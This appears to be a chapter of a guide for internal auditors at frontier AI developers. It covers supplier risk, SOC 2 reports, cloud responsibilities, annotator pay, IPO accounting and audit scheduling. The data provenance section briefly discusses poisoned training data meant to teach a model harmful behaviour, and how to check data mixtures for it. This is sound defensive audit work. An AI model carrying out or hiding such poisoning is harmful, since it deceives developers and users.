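In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that was not intended for public use. Within days, a small unauthorised group was also using it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers had taken from Mercor to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but still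 had access when the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (eWeek, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

If the report is right, a leak at one supplier helped people exploit a weakness at another. So after any supplier breach, auditors should check which other controls depended on the leaked information staying secret. They should also check that nobody can use a model merely by knowing its address.

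### Ranking six suppliers

The IIA requires auditors to assess whether the company ranks its suppliers by risk. The example developer ranks them by spending, which puts a free library like LiteLLM last. The auditors propose ranking them by access instead, meaning the most sensitive thing that a supplier, or someone who breaks into it, could read or change. If two suppliers have similar access, the one that would take longer to replace ranks higher.

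| Supplier | Access | Time to replace | Yearly spending | Rank by spending | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cloud provider | Model weights | 18 months | $3 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Free software library | Passwords that lead to the weights | 6 weeks | $0 | 6 | 2 |
| Expert annotation firm | Unreleased models; training methods | 4 months | $60 million | 3 | 3 |
| Outside testing firm | Unreleased models | 2 months | $2 million | 4 | 4 |
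| Data seller | Contents of the files it delivers | 3 months | $120 million | 2 | 5 |
| Web analytics firm | Customers' names and email addresses | 1 week | $300,000 | 5 | 6 |

The ranking only partly determines how the auditors spend their hours. They can do little inside the cloud provider's buildings, so they mainly examine the developer's own cloud settings. They need only a few days to check which systems use the library and who approves new versions.

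### An annotation firm from selection to exit

The IIA divides a supplier relationship into selection, contracting, onboarding, monitoring and offboarding. The auditors follow the expert annotation firm through these stages.

Before choosing a supplier, a company should write down why it needs one and check the candidates. The file shows that the data team chose this firm in nine days to meet a training deadline. The firm returned its security questionnaire three weeks after its workers started.

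The contract has a named manager and the required signatures. It lets the developer inspect the firm "on reasonable request", but sets no deadline for the firm to agree and doesn't mention subcontractors. Three subcontractors supply 1,900 of the firm's 2,600 workers, so the right covers only about a quarter of the people who see the developer's data. A usable clause would specify who may inspect, which records and sites they may see, how much notice they must give, and that the firm must obtain the same right from its subcontractors. The developer has never used its existing right, and the auditors recommend trying it before the contract comes up for renewal.

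Onboarding should give workers only the access they need. The auditors find that every annotator can see all the developer's projects, including instructions for an unannounced model.

Monitoring includes checking that the supplier's reports are reliable. Suppose an annotation supplier reports each quarter that all its workers have completed security training. The auditors pick 40 workers from the labelling tool's login records and ask for their certificates. Nine workers, all at subcontractors, have none.

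The developer still uses this supplier, so the auditors test the exit stage on a labelling company dropped in the spring. The developer should have cut off the company's access and made it return or destroy any sensitive data. Twenty-six of the company's accounts still work, and nobody has asked whether it deleted the data. The head of data closes the accounts that day and agrees to hold back each departing supplier's final payment until it confirms deletion in writing. This is weak evidence, since the supplier could keep a copy, but it gives the developer a claim against the supplier if the data turns up later.

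### How to read a SOC 2 report

The auditors can't visit hundreds of suppliers, so they rely partly on SOC 2 reports, which can cover a supplier's controls for security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy. They prefer Type 2 reports, which test whether the controls worked over a period, to Type 1 reports, which cover a single date. The supplier sets the scope and, as the security specialist Zeltser points out, also chooses the auditor who writes the report.

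ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers only security at the British hosting company, from August 2024 to July 2025. It excludes the cloud services that ANS gets from Microsoft's Azure. The accounting firm that examined ANS did not test the guards, locks and visitor checks at Azure's data centers, so a customer that depends on them also needs Azure's report.

The report also lists seven controls that ANS assumes its customers have. Customers must, for example, tell ANS immediately about a compromised account, make their own recovery plans, and supply a list of people who may approve security changes. The favourable opinion holds only if customers do these things. An internal auditor at a customer should turn each item into a test, such as comparing the list of approvers with current staff, because someone who has left may still be able to approve a change.

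The detailed results are worth reading even when the opinion is favourable. ANS requires staff to acknowledge its handbook and code of conduct every year. The accounting firm asked the head of compliance about this, then read the handbook, and noted no problem either time. It then looked for the signed forms of 25 employees and found that none had acknowledged the documents. Missing signatures are a minor security issue, but the example shows how little an interview can prove. When interviews are a report's only evidence for an important control, the auditors ask the supplier for records.

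Some reports may deserve less trust than others. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to accounting firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies this and says independent auditors are responsible for the opinions. The allegations remain unproven, but accountants had already raised concerns about unreliable reports. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, one accountant describes firms whose reports are identical apart from the client's logo.

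The AICPA, the American accountants' institute behind SOC 2, now tells the accountants who review other firms' work to look for this. Reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, and identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests count against the firm (Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026)). The example developer's auditors can make a simpler comparison of the reports of several suppliers that used the same accounting firm.

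A supplier can still be breached even if its audit report is accurate. LiteLLM claimed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification on its website around the time of the attack, as TechInformed noted, and is now redoing both. A SOC 2 report on an annotation firm also doesn't normally show whether the firm's labels are correct or whether its subcontractors treat workers decently.

### Who secures what in the cloud

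Cloud providers divide security work with their customers. Amazon Web Services' *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer is responsible for the operating system on its virtual machines, its own applications and its firewall settings. A developer that leaves its storage open to the internet is therefore responsible for that exposure.

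The exact division of responsibility varies with the service. The example developer's auditors list all 62 cloud services the company uses and ask who installs updates, controls access, holds the encryption keys and reads the logs for each one. For five of the services, nobody at the company can say who installs updates. One team moved its data from a rented database, which the provider updated, to ordinary virtual machines to save money. The team didn't realise that it was now responsible for updates, and the machines have gone 11 months without an update. The auditors report a major finding, and the head of infrastructure agrees that no team may switch services until it has answered the same four questions.

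### Suppliers with powerful investors

The example developer's main cloud provider owns 14% of the developer and appoints one of its directors. When the auditors ask to inspect a data center, the provider refuses. It has some reason to refuse, because inspections by thousands of customers would create a security risk. But the developer's executives may hesitate to press a shareholder whose money and computing power they need, and they could not credibly threaten to leave, because leaving takes 18 months.

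The auditors can find out how the company dealt with the balance of power, though they can't change it. They check whether the provider's director stayed out of the board's vote on the contract, which rights the company asked for, and which it gave up. The minutes show that the director voted, and that the board never heard that the company had dropped its request for logs of access by the provider's staff. The auditors recommend a new vote without that director, and an inspection by an outside specialist whom both companies accept. The developer could also gain some leverage by moving one product to a second provider. The accounts of such a deal need a separate audit.

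A developer's competitor may also buy a stake in one of its suppliers. In June 2025, Meta paid around $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labelled data for Google and OpenAI, among others. The stake carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Scale's customers had reason to worry that Meta would learn about their work through him, even without voting rights.

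After Scale AI's deal with Meta, Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and spoke to several competitors within the week. Google had intended to pay Scale about $200 million that year, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. According to Verdict, Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024, or about 17%. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it began withdrawing before the deal and needed more specialised data. Just after the deal, however, OpenAI's chief financial officer had signalled that the work would continue.

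By then OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, where the LiteLLM breach happened nine months later. Changing suppliers can therefore replace one confidentiality risk with another. The example developer's auditors look for a contract clause that requires notice of a change in ownership and lets the developer end the contract and have its data deleted. They also ask the data team to name two firms that could take over the work, and to check that at least one has the capacity.

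### Annotators' pay and conditions

Metz writes that Scale began with large numbers of contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually added better-paid ones with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Higher pay doesn't make the work secure. Some contractors lost work because they could not log hours after an attack on third-party software led Meta to pause its projects with Mercor, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*, which cites WIRED and Business Insider.

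Such reports give little idea of what a typical annotator earns, especially at a subcontractor, so the auditors work it out for their own suppliers. The example developer's contract requires at least $10 an hour. One subcontractor pays $0.40 per task and advertises $12 an hour, which assumes 30 tasks an hour. The labelling tool's logs show that the median worker completes 22, worth $8.80. The subcontractor refuses to pay for 10% of tasks, and workers spend an unpaid hour on training and waiting for every eight hours of labelling. Their real pay is:

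(8 × $8.80 × 0.9) ÷ 9 = $7.04 an hour

The auditors could do most of this calculation without access to the payroll, because the developer owns the logs and the subcontractor publishes its rates. They would learn about the unpaid hour by interviewing workers without a manager present. They would also ask whether workers can refuse disturbing material, get help after seeing it, and complain without losing their jobs.

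Low pay can damage the data too, since people paid by the task have a reason to hurry. The auditors have specialists relabel 300 tasks from this subcontractor and 300 from one that pays by the hour. The specialists disagree with 14% of the labels from this subcontractor and 6% of those from the hourly one. Pay may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups did somewhat different tasks. The head of data agrees to require hourly pay that covers training and waiting time, and to repeat the comparison in three months on identical tasks.

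### Tracing data to its source

The provenance of a dataset is the record of where it came from and who changed it. To test that record, the auditors pick 50 examples at random from the finished training data and follow each one back through mixing, filtering and delivery to the original document or the person who wrote it. At every handover, they compare the file's fingerprint with the one on record.

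The auditors trace 44 of 50 examples back to their original source. Four others lead to a data seller that bought them from another firm and won't name it. The remaining two changed after delivery because a researcher corrected mistakes by hand without recording the corrections. The auditors report both gaps. A separate audit covers whether the company has the right to use the material.

Matching fingerprints show that nobody changed a file after the company first recorded it, but someone may have poisoned the file before then, altering it to teach the model harmful behaviour. If one example in 10,000 were poisoned, a sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one. The auditors therefore treat the sample as a test of record-keeping, and look separately at who could alter the data, how the company scans it, and how it tests the trained model.

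*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that training data with little effect on its own can make a model misbehave once clean data is added, so checking datasets one at a time is not enough. The auditors check that the data team also reviews the final mixture, and that the company knows which mixture went into each model.

As a test, the auditors name one dataset, pretend that its seller has reported tampering, and ask the data team to list every model trained on it. The team takes three days to answer and leaves out a small model that now runs in the customer-service product. The head of data agrees to have the training system save a list of datasets at the start of every run.

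## Financial and legal compliance audits

The example developer's main cloud provider is also one of its shareholders, so the auditors have to examine the financial dealings between the two companies as well as security. Their financial work will grow when the company lists its shares on a US stock exchange. They want to meet their legal requirements and still have enough hours to audit model weights and release decisions. All figures for the developer are illustrative.

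Most of this work is the same as at any large software company. The auditors check that payroll pays only real employees, that someone approved each purchase and the goods arrived, that tax returns agree with the accounts, and that the privacy notice matches what the company collects. Outside accountants already test many of the financial controls, and the internal auditors rely on those tests where they can. They spend the rest of their time on matters an ordinary audit program would not cover.

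### Computing commitments

A frontier developer reserves computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use. It generally has to pay even if demand falls, but most of the promised payments don't appear as debts in its accounts until the supplier delivers.

Anthropic is the best public example. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At the end of 2025, it had $54.6 billion of computing commitments that it could not cancel, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article on a draft filing that Reuters obtained. By November 2026, its computing commitments were $895.4 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion per quarter.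 This comparison overstates the burden, because revenue had grown by roughly 45% in three months. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time.

Commentators on Anthropic's October filing gave very different totals for the company's commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gave $441 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion, probably because they included different contracts. An internal auditor therefore starts with the company's definition of a commitment, then compares the signed contracts with the finance department's list, checking minimum payments, start dates and cancellation rights.

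The example developer's finance department lists nine such contracts, worth $28 billion. The auditors ask the suppliers for every amendment and find one that nobody had told the finance department about. The head of infrastructure had signed it to secure more chips, and it added $1.2 billion. The chief financial officer agrees that no order above $50 million is valid without a second signature from finance.

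Fixed payments also make it more expensive to delay a release, because the company pays for the chips while it earns nothing from the model. The auditors tell the board which payments fall due around each planned launch, so that directors know what pressure the release committee is under.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they also supply its computing power, sell its models and compete with it. OpenAI depends similarly on Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that observers expect it to list in 2027. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* also reports that close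 to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than its total revenue.

If a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a developer and the developer spends $1 billion on the provider's computers, the provider gets its money back, owns new shares, and reports $1 billion of sales. This can be a sensible deal for both companies, but there is a risk that the price of the computing includes a hidden payment for the investment.

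The example developer buys 1.25 billion chip-hours a year from its provider at $2.40 each, for a total of $3 billion. The auditors get two quotes for similar chips, both close to $2.00, so the company may be paying $500 million a year above the market price. The infrastructure team explains that the provider guarantees capacity, which the other suppliers wouldn't do. The auditors can't say what the guarantee is worth, but they find that nobody estimated its value before signing. They also check whether the investment and the computing contract depend on each other, because the accountants may have to treat them as a single deal if they do.

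### Gross or net revenue

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud partner, the partner keeps part of the price. The developer may report either the full price or only its own share as revenue. Suppose the customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20, and the developer spends $50 running the model.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's share, as a cost | $20 | – |
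| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A developer that sets the price and is responsible for delivery is usually the "principal" and reports the full $100. If the partner does these things, the developer reports $80.

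Anthropic reports gross revenue on sales through Amazon and Google because it considers itself the principal. OpenAI reportedly told investors and staff that this inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions. In 2025, Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through the two companies, 47% of its total, and paid them about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Net reporting would have reduced its revenue that year from nearly $4.6 billion to about $4.2 billion. This difference is well below the billions OpenAI described, although it would have been larger in 2026 as sales grew.

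The example developer has 11 contracts with partners and records the revenue from all of them gross. The auditors read each contract to see who sets prices, who repairs the service and who pays refunds. In three contracts the partner does all of this, so the finance department changes that revenue to net. The auditors also compare the partners' sales reports with the developer's request logs, because a partner that collects the customers' money could underreport sales.

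### Usage and training costs

Customers of AI models often pay for what they use. If a customer buys $1,000 of credit in December and uses $300 of it by the end of the month, the developer has earned $300 of revenue for that year and still owes the customer $700 of service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) reports that customers' usage similarly affects when Anthropic records its revenue.

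To test this, the example developer's auditors recalculate 60 invoices from the request logs and the price list. The sample includes invoices from the last week of the year, when staff could move sales from one year to the next. The auditors find that two customers paid for failed requests because the meter counted tokens even when the model returned an error.

Training costs require more judgment. US companies generally record research and development as an expense when they spend the money, but they may spread some software costs over several years. A $600 million training run would reduce this year's profit by $600 million if the company expensed it, or by $300 million in each of two years if it could spread the cost. Spreading the cost makes a fast-growing company look more profitable at first. The auditors check that the company recorded its reasons for choosing a method and uses that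 method for every model.

The developer also has to divide its computing bill between research and serving customers. If staff label customer work as research, the product's margin looks higher than it is. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so mislabeling 5% of that spending would put about $450 million in the wrong category. The example developer's auditors pick 60 jobs from the cluster records and ask what each one did. Five jobs that answered customers' requests were labeled as research because engineers had borrowed a research cluster on a busy day.

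Companies may also publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out some costs. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. The amended filing showed an operating loss of $567 million. Both figures can be correct, but an investor needs to see which costs make up the difference of about $2.4 billion. An auditor would check that the company left out the same kinds of cost every quarter.

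Some reported losses also involve no spending. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion because its rising share price made certain notes more valuable to their holders. Auditors would ask who calculated the notes' value and whether anyone independent repeated the calculation.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley timetable

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404(a) of the act requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and section 404(b) requires the outside accounting firm to give its own opinion on that assessment, called an attestation.

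A newly listed company can normally leave management's assessment out of its first annual report. The attestation is required for a large company once it has reported to investors for 12 months and filed one annual report. Companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion can qualify for a longer exemption as "emerging growth companies", but Anthropic did not check the box for that status in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell its shares.

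In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed exempting every company from attestation for its first 60 months. The table applies the current and proposed timetables to Anthropic, assuming its financial year ends in December and its shares stay valuable.

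| Annual report for | Management's assessment | Attestation under current rules | Attestation under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No | No | No |
| 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2028 to 2030 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2031 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SEC argues that attestation is expensive, especially for small companies, and that lower costs would encourage more companies to go public. It concedes that attestation makes management's reports more reliable and may uncover weaknesses that managers missed. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that going without attestation would become the default for about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis, including many that are already exempt. The cost argument is weak for frontier developers, because a company with $17 billion of revenue in a quarter can afford an attestation. The 60-month wait would still apply to companies of any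 size, according to Accounting Today's *SEC proposes to simplify reporting and auditing requirements*.

### Whether an exchange requires internal audit

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, according to *IPOs* (2026), a post on a website for company lawyers. Newly listed companies have a year to set one up. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it.

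The NYSE now wants to give newly listed companies five years to set up an internal audit function. It argues that their managers have many competing duties and that an audit function is hard to build while a company is still growing, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* reports more than 100 comment letters. The IIA asked for more time to comment in its *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026) and later urged the SEC to reject the change (Cohn, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, 2026).

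*Letter Type A*, a form letter, exaggerates when it warns of five years with "absolutely no independent oversight" of a new company's controls, because outside accountants would still audit the financial statements. The IIA also represents people whose jobs depend on such rules. But if the SEC adopts both proposals, a frontier developer could list on the NYSE and go five years with neither an internal audit unit nor an attestation. Fast growth is also a poor reason for delay at these companies, since people bypass controls when a company is growing quickly.

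The example developer's board decides to keep its audit unit whichever exchange it chooses, and writes this into the audit committee's rules.

### Statements about safety

A company that sells shares in the United States is liable to the buyers if its registration statement contains a materially false or misleading claim, even if nobody intended to deceive them. A claim is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors can also sue over later statements, but for fraud they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. This liability is in addition to any liability under the state laws on safety frameworks.

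Vague claims such as "we care about safety" are hard to prove false. A specific claim is riskier for the company and easier to audit. The example developer's lawyers have drafted this sentence:

> No model reaches customers until it has passed our safeguard tests.

The auditors know this is untrue, because the June release went ahead before its classifier test had a result. The general counsel changes the sentence to describe the company's policy and adds that the company broke it once. The auditors then check each of the draft's 44 factual claims about safety, asking who can prove it and with which record. They can't find evidence for seven of the claims, and the lawyers remove or correct them.

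A statement in the filing can also become false before the company lists. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its filing in June 2026, published a version in October, and added text on AI safety in an amendment in early November. A developer may release several models in that much time, so the auditors should check the final text again.

The lawyers must also not leave out important dangers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in its filing. Parekh counts 94 pages of risks in the same filing, but length is a poor test of candour. Auditors can instead compare the risks that the company describes to investors with those in its internal risk reports, and ask the lawyers to explain each difference.

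### Staff share sales

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026). Staff at a frontier developer often know things that would move the share price, such as a poor evaluation result, a delayed model or a security breach, and trading on such information is illegal.

A company usually lets employees sell its shares only during certain periods and requires some of them to get approval first. To prepare for going public, the example developer has drawn up a list of 260 employees who need approval, mostly executives and finance staff. The auditors compare this list with the people who learned of the last three serious incidents before customers did, and find that 85 researchers and on-call engineers are missing from it. After the company goes public, they will repeat the test with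 actual trades.

Owning shares can also affect employees' safety decisions. A researcher whose savings depend on the share price has a reason to keep quiet about a problem just before a sale. The auditors therefore check whether employees report fewer concerns in the weeks before they can sell shares.

### Copyright, privacy and consumer claims

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. In June 2025, a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

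So it matters how a company acquires its data, as well as what it does with it. The example developer's auditors choose 40 datasets and ask for proof of purchase, a licence or a written legal opinion for each, and find that three have none of these. They also search all storage for files from known pirate libraries, including folders that no training run used. If they find any, the lawyers must decide what to do, since one rule may require the company to delete the files and another may require it to preserve them as evidence. The auditors also compare the lawyers' list of claims with the accounts, because the company must record any loss that is probable and that the accountants can estimate.

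Privacy law creates a similar conflict, because a safety team may want to store conversations to investigate misuse while customers want the company to delete them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discusses data retention issues with its Fable model in its filing. The auditors trace 25 deletion requests through chat histories, backups, monitoring records, suppliers' systems and training data. European law normally gives the company a month to respond. The product team deleted all 25 conversations on time, but four remained in a copy that researchers had made to train a classifier.

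Consumer claims concern harm to the people who use a model. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Auditors can examine how a company handles warnings, though they can't decide what caused such a death. At the example developer, they select 20 complaints of serious harm and check whether each reached the lawyers and the safeguards team, and whether staff preserved the conversation. Six went no further than customer support, where staff had filed them as refund requests. The auditors also compare advertisements with test results. If the company calls a product suitable for teenagers, it needs evidence from tests designed with that age group in mind.

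### Export orders and government access

Most export compliance work at a developer is keeping banned customers out. The auditors sample accounts, check who owns the companies behind them, and look for customers who reach the models through a reseller. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export, so the auditors check what research staff can access.

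A government can also restrict a model that customers already use. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses this case and an executive order from the same month. The order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

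The example developer's auditors run a withdrawal exercise. The general counsel announces an invented order to block one model for all customers outside the United States. Using test copies of each system, engineers block the developer's own service in 50 minutes, but a cloud partner takes 26 hours to respond because the person named in the contract has left. Two overseas offices still have access the next day because nobody thought of employees as foreign users. The head of infrastructure agrees to keep a list of every route to each model and to repeat the exercise twice a year.

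The framework for early access is voluntary, so the auditors take their criteria from the company's agreement with the government. They check that officials received the same version that customers later got, that the transfer was secure, and that any concerns officials raised reached the release committee. They also check that the company's public claims are accurate, for example that it does not imply it gave the government 30 days when it gave three.

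Disputes with a government can also affect sales. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. An auditor would check that government contracts state the limits on use and that the finance department knows how much revenue depends on those contracts.

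### Trusts and public benefit duties

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its filing, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

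An auditor can check whether a board considered the public at all, though not measure whether it struck the right balance between the public and shareholders. The auditor would read the board papers for major decisions, such as a release or a large computing contract. If ten papers include revenue estimates and only two mention people outside the company, the process is poorly designed. Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and auditors can check the facts in that report.

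Auditors would check that the Trust's trustees hold no shares in the company, receive information in time to use it, and approve the decisions that the rules reserve for them. Because the founders have so many votes, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors. It still needs an independent audit committee, to which an internal audit unit can report.

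The example developer is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its auditors a legal basis for treating public safety as a company objective when they rank risks.

### Controls that finance and safety share

Going public can quickly use up an audit unit's time. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, audit departments at companies applying Sarbanes-Oxley planned to spend a far larger share of their effort on financial reporting than other departments did. The work may be heaviest at the start. A 2011 study by SEC staff found that audit fees rose steeply when section 404 of the act first took effect, though the cost of compliance fell after regulators issued new standards and guidance.

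Section 404(a) makes management responsible for the assessment, so internal auditors don't have to do all the testing. The example developer's finance department asks its internal auditors to test 240 controls at 12 hours each. That would take 2,880 hours, more than three times as long as the weight security audit. The internal auditors and the outside accountants agree that only 150 of these controls could prevent a material error. Finance staff who don't operate the controls test 100 of the 150, which leaves the internal auditors with 50 controls, or 600 hours of testing.

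Some of these controls also protect the public, so a single test can serve both purposes.

| Control | What it protects in the accounts | What it protects in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Only approved staff can change prices and payments | Only approved staff can read the weights |
| Change log | Nobody alters the billing meter without review | Nobody alters a filter or system prompt without review |
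| Cluster job records | Computing costs carry the right label | The company can find unapproved uses of a model |
| Request log | Customers pay for what they used | Auditors can date a launch and investigate misuse |

Eighteen of the auditors' 50 financial controls concern access or changes. Testing one of these separately for finance and safety would take 24 hours, but a combined test takes 15. Across all 18, the unit saves 162 hours, nearly twice what it spends each year on checks before major releases. In one combined test, the auditors find that a single administrator can edit both the price list and the classifier's settings without a second approval. The company fixes both problems with one change to the login system.

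A test used for both financial and safety audits has to meet the stricter of the two standards. Outside accountants look for errors large enough to affect an investor's decision, so they may reasonably ignore an old user account on a research cluster that has no effect on the financial statements. But that user account could still expose the model weights, so the internal auditors set the scope and sample size for safety first, then give the accountants the part they need.

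## Scheduling audits when models change every few weeks

The example developer's auditors know which audits matter most and roughly how long each takes, but they also have to decide when to do them. Planning the whole year in January is reasonable for payroll audits but unrealistic for model audits, because the company's models and rules will probably have changed a lot by December. All the developer's figures are again illustrative.

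### How quickly a yearly plan goes out of date

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list 11 model launches between February 5 and October 7, 2026, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. That is one launch every 25 days on average, though some were small models that would need only a light review. The launches were unevenly spaced, with none in March and three in the 15 days from September 22. An auditor who had booked one release review a month would have had no launch to review in March and more than the schedule allowed for in autumn.

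The product also changes between launches. In October 2026, Anthropic recorded changes to its developer platform on 15 days. One change let an agent write a program that runs many other agents. Another limited which web addresses an agent could open, to reduce the risk of leaking data. Either could make last month's audit of agents' permissions out of date.

Models' abilities also grow during the year. METR measures them by time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a year, this gives:

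2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

A plan written in January would therefore be based on models that can handle tasks only a tenth as long as December's models can. Over three months, the length of task that models can handle grows about 1.8-fold.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If that also holds for the 3.6-month figure, horizons grow between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time have a large systematic error. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast of when models reach a given horizon by about four months.

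A tenfold rise in time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So auditors should use the trend to decide how often to revisit a plan, and judge a particular model by evaluations of that model.

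### Plans revised every quarter

The example developer's auditors always plan four quarters ahead. The plan for the coming quarter has start dates and named auditors, the next quarter's lists audits with hours, and the last two quarters' list only units. Every three months, the auditors update their risk estimates, rank the remaining audits again and add a new quarter at the end. Each update takes about 40 hours.

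For each unit, the auditors also write down what would make the last audit's result out of date. For weight security, this might be a new research cluster, and for a computing contract, it might be an amendment. If neither the staff nor the software has changed since last spring's payroll audit, its result is probably still valid, and the auditors can spend the time elsewhere.

The main weakness of a rolling plan is that it makes delay easy. An executive can ask for "just one more quarter" four times, and each request may sound reasonable. The example developer's auditors can grant one postponement of an audit if the unit carries catastrophic risk, but a second needs a board vote. Postponements do not extend the 18-month limit between minimum audits.

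### Audits triggered by events

Some events need auditors' attention before the next revision of the audit plan. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026 to customers in its Daybreak program, before broader availability. That was four weeks after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. An audit plan revised on July 1 and October 1 would have missed the whole period between that conclusion and the launch.

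The example developer's auditors therefore agree in advance which events start an audit. Each audit begins with a short review, after which they decide whether a full audit is worth the hours.

| Event | First look | Start | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a capability threshold, or the company can't rule it out | Are the required safeguards working? | Within two working days | 80 |
| The company amends its safety framework | What got weaker, and which coming release benefits? | Within five working days | 30 |
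| A serious incident or near miss | Has anyone saved the records? After containment, could it happen elsewhere? | The same day | 60 |
| A government blocks a model or allows it back | Did every route close, and did the same version return? | The next working day | 40 |

The case in the last row is worth planning for, even if it seems rare. In June 2026, a US order blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the model launched.

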